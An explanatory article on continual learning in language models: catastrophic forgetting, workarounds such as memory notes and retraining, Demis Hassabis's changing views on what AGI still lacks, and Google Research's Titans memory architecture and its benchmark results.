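# Google DeepMind and Google Research on continual learning as a missing capability for AGI

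## Why language models stop learning once they are trained

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing existing ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, mostly lack it. A developer finishes training the model, then releases a version whose internal numbers don't change as people use it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, counts this among the gaps between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Google Research has published two designs, Titans and Hope, in which some of those numbers keep changing while the model runs.

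Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, while Titans and Hope come from Google Research, a separate unit. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) signed *Introducing Nested Learning*, the post that presented Hope, as members of Google Research. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, would lead the unit as senior vice president and oversee the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

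### From training to a frozen model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, of which a large model has many billions. These start at random values. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and condenses the error into a single number, the loss. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the gradient, and the program uses it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

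new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal about grammar, facts and techniques. Post-training then updates the weights in the same way, using example answers and scored attempts at tasks, so that the model follows instructions. Researchers often measure how well training has worked by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

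After training, the developer freezes the weights. To answer a prompt, the model runs only the forward calculation from text to probabilities, without computing a loss or gradient or updating the weights. One reason for not updating them is the resources required. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ranks the weights as the most resource-intensive place to store anything new, since each update needs backpropagation and suitable alignment data. Another reason is that many users normally share one set of weights, so an update based on one person's conversation would change the answers everyone else receives.

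Testing gives developers another reason to keep a model's weights fixed after training. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the document Google DeepMind published with the model, reports the results of automated safety evaluations, red-teaming, and checks against capability thresholds in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Those results apply to the weights the company tested, and would gradually stop applying to the product if its weights drifted in use.

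A frozen model has a knowledge cutoff. Claude Fable 5, for example, learned from data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Anything later has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents or search results the surrounding software adds.

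Language models can pick up new abilities from text in their context window, which is called in-context learning. Shown a few lines of an invented notation, a good model will continue in the same notation. The model's weights do not change, so it loses the new ability when the text leaves the window. In-context learning is easy to mistake for continual learning because the user sees the model's behaviour change. Hou and colleagues distinguish the two by whether something from the episode is written back into the system and influences what it does later, as happens in continual learning. Behrouz and Mirrokni compare present models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but forms no new ones. The comparison is fair to the model on its own, but somewhat less fair to the products built around it, because they store notes.

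Classical research defines the problem more strictly. Tasks 1 to K arrive one after another, each with its own data. At task k, the learner updates its weights with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. The goal is to keep the total expected loss over tasks 1 to k low. This is hard mainly because access to old data is restricted; otherwise, the learner could train on all the tasks together.

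### Catastrophic forgetting

Taking more gradient steps on new material can keep a model up to date, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network's weights adjust to something new. Even a model with two weights can show this.

Suppose a model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2. Task A has one input, (1, 1), and its right answer is 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it, since 1 + 1 = 2. The model is then trained only on task B, which has input (1, 0) and right answer 3. It first returns 1, which is too low by 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. The second input is 0, so w2 doesn't change. With a learning rate of one half, w1 moves from 1 through 2, 2.5 and 2.75 towards 3, and the weights converge to (3, 1). The model now answers task B correctly, but for task A it returns 3 + 1 = 4 instead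 of 2.

The model could have fit both tasks with weights of (3, −1), which give 3 − 1 = 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on B could not produce these weights because nothing in B's data affects w2, and the data from A that would have lowered w2 were no longer there. The model forgot task A because it was trained on the tasks in sequence, not because it lacked capacity, so making a network bigger does not by itself prevent forgetting.

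Much of the classical literature is about ways to get from (1, 1) to (3, −1). Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new. If training alternates between the tasks, solving each fully in turn, w2 goes from 1 to 0, to −0.5, to −0.75 and on towards −1. Gradient projection allows only changes that don't affect the old answers. Here that means raising w1 and lowering w2 by equal amounts, which leads straight to (3, −1) but requires a record of which directions the old tasks depend on. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before. Here, a separate penalty on each weight, as strong as the pull of the new task, stops training at (2, 1), where the answers to both tasks are off by one. A developer can also give task B its own weights, which avoids the interference but enlarges the model with every task.

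The example also works as a small associative memory, a store that returns a value when given the matching key. Here the inputs are the keys and the answers are the values. A's key and B's key overlap in their first entry, so storing B's answer changes A's. If B's input had been (1, −1), the changes to the two weights would have cancelled out on A's input, and A's answer would have stayed at 2. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of purposes, and overlap is normal.

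Experiments on real models support this, with some qualifications. Hou and colleagues cite measurements by Luo and colleagues in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction training went on. Among models of one to seven billion weights, the larger ones declined more. Models trained on TRACE, a benchmark that presents one new task after another, also lost some of their ability to follow instructions and some of their safety training. Zheng and colleagues found that part of the measured decline is recoverable, because the model keeps the knowledge but becomes less well fitted to the task. Holding the bottom layers fixed largely prevents this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget more when their outputs on the new task move further from those of the original model. The kind of training therefore matters, because reinforcement learning,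 which trains a model on its own attempts, tends to settle on solutions close to the original, while fine-tuning on text from elsewhere has no such tendency and can end up far away.

### What developers do instead

Gradient steps are risky and take a lot of compute, so most of what passes for learning in deployed systems happens outside the weights. Hou and colleagues describe three layers: the weights, external memory, and the context window. With each layer outward from the weights, writing takes less compute and the contents are easier to inspect, but recall is less reliable and capacity is smaller.

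The simplest measure is a longer context window, which lets the model read more at once. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts up to a million tokens. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model of that name in October as Google's latest frontier model. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that its window is also about a million tokens, but that the input, intermediate reasoning and output all share that space. A long window keeps the exact wording of everything in it and requires no training.

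A model that can take in that much text may not be able to use all of it. The usual check is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which testers plant a fact in a very long text and ask the model to find it. On a version with eight planted facts in 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, up from 91.8% for its immediate predecessor. Hou and colleagues argue that attention over long contexts is uneven and that useful information does not grow in step with length. The Gemini scores suggest that this weakness is shrinking, at least for looking things up in about an eighth of the full window. But finding a planted fact is much easier than learning a trade from a million tokens of experience, which the test does not measure.

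The context window also fills up. Software then has to drop old text or compress it into a summary, which loses detail. Hou and colleagues mention a coding case in which compression can silently undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. The rest is lost when the session ends. As Anthropic wrote in the announcement of a developer workshop, *Agents that remember* (2026), "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned."

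**Retrieval and saved notes.** The workshop's remedy was persistent memory, a store of text outside the model that software searches and copies from when needed. Google's Personal Intelligence, a feature of the Gemini app, works this way on a large scale. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed the million-token window by orders of magnitude, so the system selects relevant pieces and places them in the window, a technique Google calls context packing. When a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, Gemini searches recent emails for the trip, looks up past restaurant reservations to infer the user's tastes, and answers from what it finds.

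Such memory is text, so users can move it between chatbots without transferring any model weights. Google's *Make the switch* describes how users can ask a rival chatbot for a summary of their preferences and paste the reply into Gemini, which saves it for later chats. These notes are useful because they survive the session, users can correct them, and adding one cannot damage the model's other abilities.

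A note helps only if the software finds it and the model applies it properly, and Venkatachary lists ways this can fail. A summary of last month's activities may draw on only a fraction of them, and the model may treat a future deadline as past. A user who has told Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. As a memory store grows, stale and low-quality entries pile up and crowd out the good ones, so Hou and colleagues argue that external memory needs a way to forget deliberately.

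Anthropic has automated some of this upkeep. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and saved memories, extracts patterns and tidies the memory store. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its outputs by using its own notes during long tasks.

*Externalizing Plasticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the model need not change at all. It proposes storing new skills in a structured notebook, which the frozen model learns only to read and execute. Hou and colleagues accept that notes, tools and rule files help, but object that a person usually revises them and that a rule file written for one project transfers badly to the next. Dreaming weakens the first objection, since the system does much of the revising itself. The second objection seems stronger,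 because a note has to put the lesson into words and much skill is hard to describe.

**Fine-tuning.** A developer can put a lesson into the model's weights by resuming training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model can then use the lesson without retrieving it or taking up space in the window, and Hou and colleagues consider recall from the weights the most stable kind. However, fine-tuning causes the forgetting described above, including the erosion of safety training. Developers reduce the damage by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small add-on modules. One such method, O-LoRA, keeps the modules for different tasks in directions at right angles to one another so that they interfere less, just as an input of (1, −1) would have left task A unaffected in the earlier example. Each module still needs data, computation and testing, so fine-tuning suits a law firm's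 document style better than something a user mentioned this morning.

**Periodic retraining.** The last substitute is to replace the model, which Google has been doing every month or two. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 2026, 3.6 to July, 3.7 to August and 3.8 to early September. The last two each build on the model before, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). This kind of continued training can limit forgetting if done carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, trained models of up to ten billion weights on new material with almost no loss on the old by raising the learning rate again and replaying a small share of the original data.

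Retraining brings broad knowledge into the weights and lets the developer test the result before anyone uses it. But it is slow, and a new model's knowledge is already months old at release. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Gemini 3.7 Flash came out in August with a cutoff in March. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, so a new release may not update everything the model knows.

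Retraining also does not give a model a memory of working with a particular user. Google does not train Gemini directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on summaries and excerpts that help to answer them. This data can change only a later version of the model, not the one that had the conversation, and it is mixed with data from many other people.

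## What Hassabis says is still missing for AGI

Hassabis thinks AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He explained on the podcast 20VC in April 2026, in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, that he uses this standard because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. By "all" he means the best that any human brain has achieved. At Davos in January 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that an AGI should be able to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and should match people's control of their bodies. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, suggested that such a system would already count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have done each of these things. He reserves "superintelligent"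 for abilities beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

He has proposed two ways to check for AGI. One is to put a system through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then give a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, July 2025). The other is to train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it could make the discovery itself. He set the cut-off at 1901, for special relativity, when he spoke at the All-In Summit, a technology conference (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025), and at 1911, for general relativity, when he spoke at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). The first test checks for consistency and the second for invention, but neither directly tests whether a system keeps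 learning after its release.

### How the list changed

In the January 2025 interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked what AGI would take. Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a distant goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory, but did not mention continual learning. By September he had added continual learning, which he described at the All-In Summit as the ability to teach a system something new, or adjust its behaviour, while it is in use. In December, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he called it a "critical missing piece", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*.

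Hassabis continued to list memory as a missing capability after he began using the term "continual learning". He named both at Davos and again in April 2026, in a talk at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator that is transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). The two overlap, but a system could store every conversation perfectly without getting better at its job.

| Date | Occasion | What he listed as missing | Forecast for AGI | Source |
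|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Big Technology | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | 3–5 years | Kantrowitz |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Consistency, invention | 50% chance by 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | Creative leaps, reasoning, consistency, continual learning | 5–10 years | The Singju Post |
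| December 2025 | Google DeepMind podcast | Consistency, good use of thinking time, awareness of its own uncertainty, continual learning | – | Versolexis |
| January 2026 | Big Technology, at Davos | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning, invention, physical intelligence | 5–10 years | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | IISc | Creativity, continual learning, long-term planning, consistency | "A few years" | IISc |
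| April 2026 | 20VC | Continual learning, memory, long-term and hierarchical planning, consistency | "Very good chance" within 5 years | Versolexis |
| April 2026 | Y Combinator | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, consistency | About 2030 | StationLM |

Four of these transcripts come from third parties, so the pattern across them deserves more weight than the exact wording. Hassabis lists consistency as missing more regularly than any other capability. He added continual learning in 2025, and by 2026 he was putting it at the front of most of his lists.

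### Consistency

Hassabis usually illustrates inconsistency with mathematics. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, yet they make elementary errors on questions worded a certain way. He calls this "jagged intelligence". At the All-In Summit, he said it was nonsense for some competitors to call their models "PhD intelligences", because the models reach that level only in some skills.

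He gives more than one cause for the errors. In December 2025 he mentioned that a model reads tokens, so it may never see a word's separate letters and may miscount them. Another cause is poor use of thinking time, the extra computation a model does before it answers. Models don't reliably use it to check their work, and he put progress on this at perhaps 50%. At Y Combinator he gave an example from his own chess games against Gemini. The model sometimes considers a move, recognises it as a blunder, fails to find anything better and plays it anyway. He thought one or two tweaks might close gaps of this kind.

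AI has since produced results much harder than the olympiad example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes its co-founder Shane Legg, lists such results, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. There is less evidence about simple mistakes. Gemini's misplaced steakhouse recommendations suggest that they persist, but don't show how common they are in the newest models. In October 2026 the French news site 24matins still described models that solve complex problems and then fail at basic logic, but its article, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), drew on Hassabis's remarks from April and included no new test.

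Consistency and continual learning are different properties. A system is consistent if its scores at a given time vary little across tasks and across wordings of the same task. It learns continually if practice at a task raises its score on that task over time without lowering its scores on others. A frozen model could score 90 on every task without ever improving, and a model that improved daily could still have scores ranging from 20 to 99.

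Solving one problem would only partly help with the other. A system that learned from corrections could stop making the errors its users point out, provided each correction carried over to other wordings. It would still struggle to count letters unless it memorised how every token is spelled. Learning can also make a system's abilities less even, as when the two-weight model above mastered task B and lost task A. Conversely, an evenly capable model with frozen weights would still have no information about last week's events. The one exception depends on which tasks are counted. If they include learning a new job over several months, a system can't be consistent across all of them without continual learning. A set of separate questions would not test for this.

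### The argument for continual learning

Hassabis has not set out his case formally, but his remarks amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AGI needs the full range of human cognitive capabilities.
2. That range includes learning from experience over months and years.
3. Current systems can't learn in this way.
4. Scaling up current methods may not give them the ability.

It follows that AGI needs continual learning, and that getting there may take new ideas, which he puts at one or two breakthroughs.

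Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human abilities, and people who define AGI differently can reject that requirement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that the term is under-defined and that he would like people to agree that we have already passed AGI. Hassabis replied that AGI has always had a scientific definition and should not become a marketing term. Lex Fridman pointed out that people have obvious gaps in their abilities too. An AGI without gaps would have more even abilities than any person, so the standard is human only in the sense that at least one person has met each part of it.

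The claim that human cognition includes learning from experience is much harder to dispute, because nearly everyone learns a new job, while very few people invent a theory of physics. Hassabis goes further and calls learning "synonymous with intelligence", but his argument only requires learning to be an important capability. A person with anterograde amnesia has lost an important capability but can still reason and hold a conversation.

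Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion without relying on a definition of AGI. Their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. If they are right, a larger training run would delay the need for continual learning but not remove it. They place much less importance on language models than Hassabis does. Sutton reckons these models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, while Hassabis is sure that large models of this type will be a key component of AGI and asks only whether they will be the whole of it.

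Whether scaling alone can reach AGI is the least settled part of the argument, and Hassabis treats it as an open question. In July 2025 he put the odds that AGI needs new ideas at 50–50. In September he thought one or two breakthroughs were probably missing, and in January 2026 he still leaned that way if pushed. By April he was back at 50–50. He has not explained why one or two breakthroughs would be enough when his lists of what is missing have four or more items, though a single advance in memory might help with several of them.

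Hassabis's best evidence that machines can keep learning comes from board games. AlphaZero learned them from scratch, and he told Kantrowitz that AlphaGo Zero also learned on top of knowledge it already had. He conceded that games are far easier than the real world, where attempts don't end in results as clear as a win or a loss.

Genewein and colleagues give some support to the view that steady work may be enough. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Most of this reduction came from many small improvements, and little from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a model might need much less computation to reach the same performance without gaining a new kind of ability. The group also thinks the current approach could run into its limits by the end of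 the decade.

### Whether machines need something like sleep

Hassabis suggested on 20VC that AI may need an equivalent of consolidation, the process that turns fresh memories into lasting ones. His doctoral research was on the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory. In his account, the brain replays important episodes from the day during sleep and gradually works some of their content into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed the idea for DQN, the program it used to master Atari games in 2013. DQN stored its past play and trained on it repeatedly, a method called experience replay.

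For a language model, the equivalent would be to save the day's interactions, pick out the useful ones and train on them together with older material. Anthropic's "dreaming" follows the same schedule but does not change the model's weights. Hassabis said he liked such dream cycles, but he agreed with his host at Y Combinator that current methods amount to duct tape.

Consolidation is a promising design, but the evidence does not show that AGI requires it. Hassabis himself said only that "maybe we need something like that". DQN shows that replay can work in a game with a clear score, and the brain shows that consolidation can work in an animal, but neither shows that it is the only way. Gradient projection and regularisation protect old knowledge without replaying anything, and Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind another algorithm, continual backprop.

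### Whether notes and retraining could be enough

The claim that current systems can't learn from experience is true of a frozen model, but Hassabis's definition of AGI applies to whole systems, which can include saved notes, a search tool and a new version of the model every month or two. If such a system could learn a trade as well as a person does, it would meet his definition regardless of where it stored what it learned.

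The August 2026 survey by Hou and colleagues offers some support for both sides. Its points about stable recall and rule files that transfer poorly suggest that changing the weights is the more reliable way to keep a skill, but they don't show that outside memory could never match it.

At Davos, Hassabis called Google's Personal Intelligence "baby steps". He said that a system should ideally go beyond using data in the context window and change the model itself, and that nobody had yet found a way to do this. At Y Combinator, he said that the lack of continual learning holds back agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, because they adapt poorly to the settings where they are used. They can do parts of a job, but people can't yet leave the whole job to them unsupervised. The second point is stronger because it concerns what systems can do rather than where they store information.

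He also doubts that a larger context window would solve the problem. Even with perfect storage, a system has to find the item that matters to the current decision, and that search takes computation. He estimates that a million tokens hold about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of someone's life, at 16 waking hours a day, would take about 1.4 billion tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given question.

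Faster retraining would also narrow the gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together these would cut the cost of training a model to a fixed standard by a factor of about 4.5 each year, so after two years a developer could afford roughly twenty such runs for the price of one today. AI may shorten the cycle further by speeding up AI research, and Genewein and colleagues think models plausibly already help produce better training data for their successors. But a model retrained weekly on everyone's data would still not have learned one person's job, so frequent retraining would help more with stale knowledge than with the problem with agents.

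### A forecast that moved while the list stayed put

In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. As late as January he had said five to ten years, and 24matins reports that he told the news outlet Axios the same in December 2025. In June, he said three to five years, give or take one, at Stanford's business school, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

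However, Hassabis moved his forecast later during 2025 before bringing it forward again. His January 2025 forecast of three to five years meant 2028 to 2030, and his January 2026 forecast of five to ten years meant 2031 to 2036. The October figure means late 2028 or 2029, which is within his original range.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, argues that his list of unsolved problems does not fit such a short forecast. If researchers have worked on these problems for decades, and Hassabis is not sure the list is complete, it is hard to see why they would solve them all within a few years. The post suggests forecasting each capability separately. That would be an improvement, because a single date for AGI does not show which problems he expects to take longest.

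None of four press accounts of the October interview reports Hassabis saying that Google DeepMind had made progress on continual learning, which would be an obvious explanation for his shorter AGI forecast. 24matins credits his confidence partly to advances in agents, and 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer" but gives no technical reason. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still expects AGI to differ from current models by thinking consistently and having original ideas.

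The explanation based on agents is hard to reconcile with his statement in April that the lack of continual learning was one of the things holding agents back. Agents may have improved enough without it to change his mind, which would strengthen the case for notes and tools, or he may expect a solution soon. His published remarks don't show which is true, so the shorter forecast is evidence of his confidence, but it doesn't show that continual learning has been solved.

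## Titans: a memory that changes while the model reads

Google Research designed Titans to handle very long inputs. Transformers need a lot of computation for such inputs because of attention, their central component. Attention gives every token a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To process a token, it compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Attention keeps every key and value uncompressed, so it can draw on any earlier token exactly, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about half a trillion.

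Recurrent models avoid this extra computation by carrying forward a fixed-size state that they update with each token. In linear attention, one of the simplest modern versions, the state is a matrix, and the model adds the product of each token's key and value to it. As these products accumulate, they interfere with one another. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) point out in *Titans* that such models save the most computation on very long texts, but a small state can't hold those texts. Their design uses attention for a limited stretch of text and adds a small neural network, the neural memory, to store what came before.

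### How the neural memory works

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v by multiplying the token's representation by two learned matrices. The neural memory, M, is an associative memory, so when given k it should return v. Its loss is the squared distance between what it returns and the right value:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss shows how the memory's weights would have to change to store the pair. Behrouz and colleagues use it as a measure of surprise. If the memory already returns something close to v, the gradient is small and the token hardly changes the weights. A picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report would produce a very large gradient, to use an example from *Titans + MIRAS*, a Google Research blog post (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025).

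Two equations update the memory at each token t:

S_t = η_t · S_(t−1) − θ_t · ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_(t−1) + S_t

S is the change that surprise makes to the memory. The step size θ sets how strongly the current token counts, like the learning rate in ordinary training. The factor η acts as momentum, setting how much of the previous change carries over and so how long surprise lasts. Surprise needs to last because the tokens that explain a surprising event may not be surprising themselves. The forgetting rate α acts as weight decay, setting what fraction of the old memory to erase, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Lead author Ali Behrouz said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Titans* that the model learns to compute all three numbers from the current token.

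To read the memory, the model turns the current input into a query q and computes M(q). This is only a forward pass, so it doesn't change the memory's weights.

A memory that is a single number, M, shows how the equations behave. The key is always 1, so the memory returns M and the gradient is 2(M − v). In this example, η = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, M and S start at zero, and the memory receives the values 2, 2 and −1 in turn.

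| Value | Gradient | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3.2 | 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 |
| −1 | 3.76 | 0.26 − 0.376 = −0.116 | 0.792 − 0.116 = 0.676 |

At the third step, the new value, −1, contradicts what the memory holds. Its gradient alone would lower M by 0.376, but momentum from the two earlier values adds 0.26. Forgetting subtracts 0.088, so M ends at 0.676, which is still positive.

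This resistance helps if the −1 is a typing error and hurts if the text has moved on to a new subject. A trained model can respond differently in the two cases because η and α depend on the token. Setting η to 0 for the third step would lower the memory to 0.416. Also setting α to 1 would erase the memory's old content and leave it at −0.376.

### Learning to memorise, and memorising

Titans has two learning loops. The outer loop is ordinary training on next-token prediction. It sets the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the calculations that produce η, θ and α, and the weights of the attention layers. The inner loop applies the two update equations to the memory. During training, the inner loop runs inside the outer one. The memory changes as the model reads a passage, and backpropagation adjusts everything else so that those changes improve the predictions. The outer loop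 thus learns how the inner loop should memorise. At test time, only the inner loop runs.

*METTA* (2026), a paper that builds on this type of memory, calls the weights that change during reading "fast" and those that stay fixed after training "slow". It counts the memory's starting weights as slow, so each new sequence begins from the same learned state.

Titans also has persistent memory, a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors hold general knowledge about the task. The name is a little misleading, because the vectors do not change at test time and so retain nothing from the model's experience after training.

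In practice, the software splits the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory as it stood at the chunk's start, so it doesn't have to finish updating the memory for one token before starting on the next. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) notes that models of this kind typically need chunks of 16 to 64 tokens, which often leaves more than 90% of a chip's peak speed unused in training. The paper proposes training one memory on large chunks and others on small chunks in parallel. With this method, Titans trained up to 17 times faster than the most accurate standard configuration and was more accurate.

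### Three ways to join the memory to attention

Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- **Memory as a context.** The model cuts the input into segments. It queries the memory with the current segment, puts the result and the persistent vectors in front of that segment, and runs attention over all of it. The output of attention then updates the memory, so attention filters what the memory stores.
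- **Memory as a gate.** The memory and a sliding-window form of attention, which covers only recent tokens, process the same input side by side. A learned gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as a layer.** The input passes through the memory first and then through sliding-window attention. Most earlier hybrids of recurrent models and attention stacked their layers like this. Its weakness is that attention sees only what the memory passes on.

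They also tested the memory alone, with no attention at all.

### The original experiments

The first version of the paper appeared at the end of 2024, and its models were small even for that time. They had 170 to 760 million weights and trained on 15 billion tokens (30 billion for the largest), in sequences of 4,000 tokens. The baselines included an improved transformer (Transformer++), recurrent models such as Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids that add attention to a recurrent model. The results at the largest size were as follows:

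| Model | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 25.21 | 48.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-H2 (hybrid) | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans, memory alone | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 18.61 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 19.07 | 50.9 |

The gain is large over the transformer but slight over the best hybrid. Behrouz and colleagues write that all three variants outperform the hybrids, but these figures don't quite support that. Memory as a context has marginally worse perplexity than Gated DeltaNet-H2, and memory as a layer has lower average accuracy, mainly because it scored 31% on a test of social reasoning where the other two variants scored 40% or more.

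The advantage was clearer in needle-in-a-haystack tests. On the hardest of three versions, at 16,000 tokens, memory as a context found the planted item 95.2% of the time, and the memory alone found it 80.6% of the time. Mamba2, DeltaNet and TTT (an earlier model that also updates a small network as it reads) all scored zero. The comparison did not include a transformer.

Removing forgetting from the memory lowered accuracy on long contexts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead lowered it to 87.1%. Replacing the multi-layer memory with a single linear layer lowered accuracy about as much as removing forgetting.

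The most widely repeated result came from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through extremely long documents and asks questions that require combining them. A small Titans model outperformed both GPT-4 and a retrieval-assisted Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many weights as the Titans model. However, the Titans model had been fine-tuned for the benchmark, while GPT-4 had not. In a separate test without fine-tuning, Titans also did better than the models it was compared with.

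The paper's claim that Titans scales to contexts of more than 2 million tokens is based on this kind of test. Behrouz told The Cognitive Revolution that accuracy was still about 70% at 10 million tokens, but warned that the long-context data were synthetic and that the model might do less well on general tasks. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *Titans* mentions a "larger context window" without giving a figure, and calls Titans "effective compared to baselines", where the earlier abstract had called it more effective than transformers. Google Research's blog post of December 2025 nevertheless repeated the 2 million figure.

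### Larger models and the Miras framework

In a footnote, the first version of *Titans* promised results for larger models. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported some that May, using a Titans memory with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, as one of the baselines for a new design. The Titans memory reached a perplexity of 15.60 on WikiText, against 18.53 for the transformer, and an average accuracy of 56.8%, against 52.3%. *ATLAS* tested the memory alone, so the result does not show how the three variants with attention perform at that size.

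*ATLAS* also reported results less favourable to Titans. On BABILong, Titans performed about as well as the ATLAS design up to a million tokens, but its score dropped at 10 million. On six tests of recalling details from a given text, Titans averaged 42.3% and the transformer 53.6%. On one of these, the transformer scored 72.5% and Titans 37.3%. A compressed memory loses details that attention keeps, which is a good reason to combine the two.

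*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents Google Research's Miras framework, which describes Titans and similar models by four choices: the structure of the memory, the loss it minimises, the rule for retaining old content, and the algorithm that updates it. Titans uses a multi-layer network, squared error, weight decay, and gradient descent with momentum. A transformer instead appends each key and value to a growing store and has no rule for forgetting. Changing these choices produced three new models. Yaad uses a loss that limits the influence of outliers, so a stray −1 in the worked example would have a limited effect on the memory. Moneta uses other measures of distance, and Memora keeps the memory's weights in the form of a probability distribution. In the 1.3-billion-weight comparison in *ATLAS*, however, Memora had slightly worse perplexity and accuracy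 than Titans.

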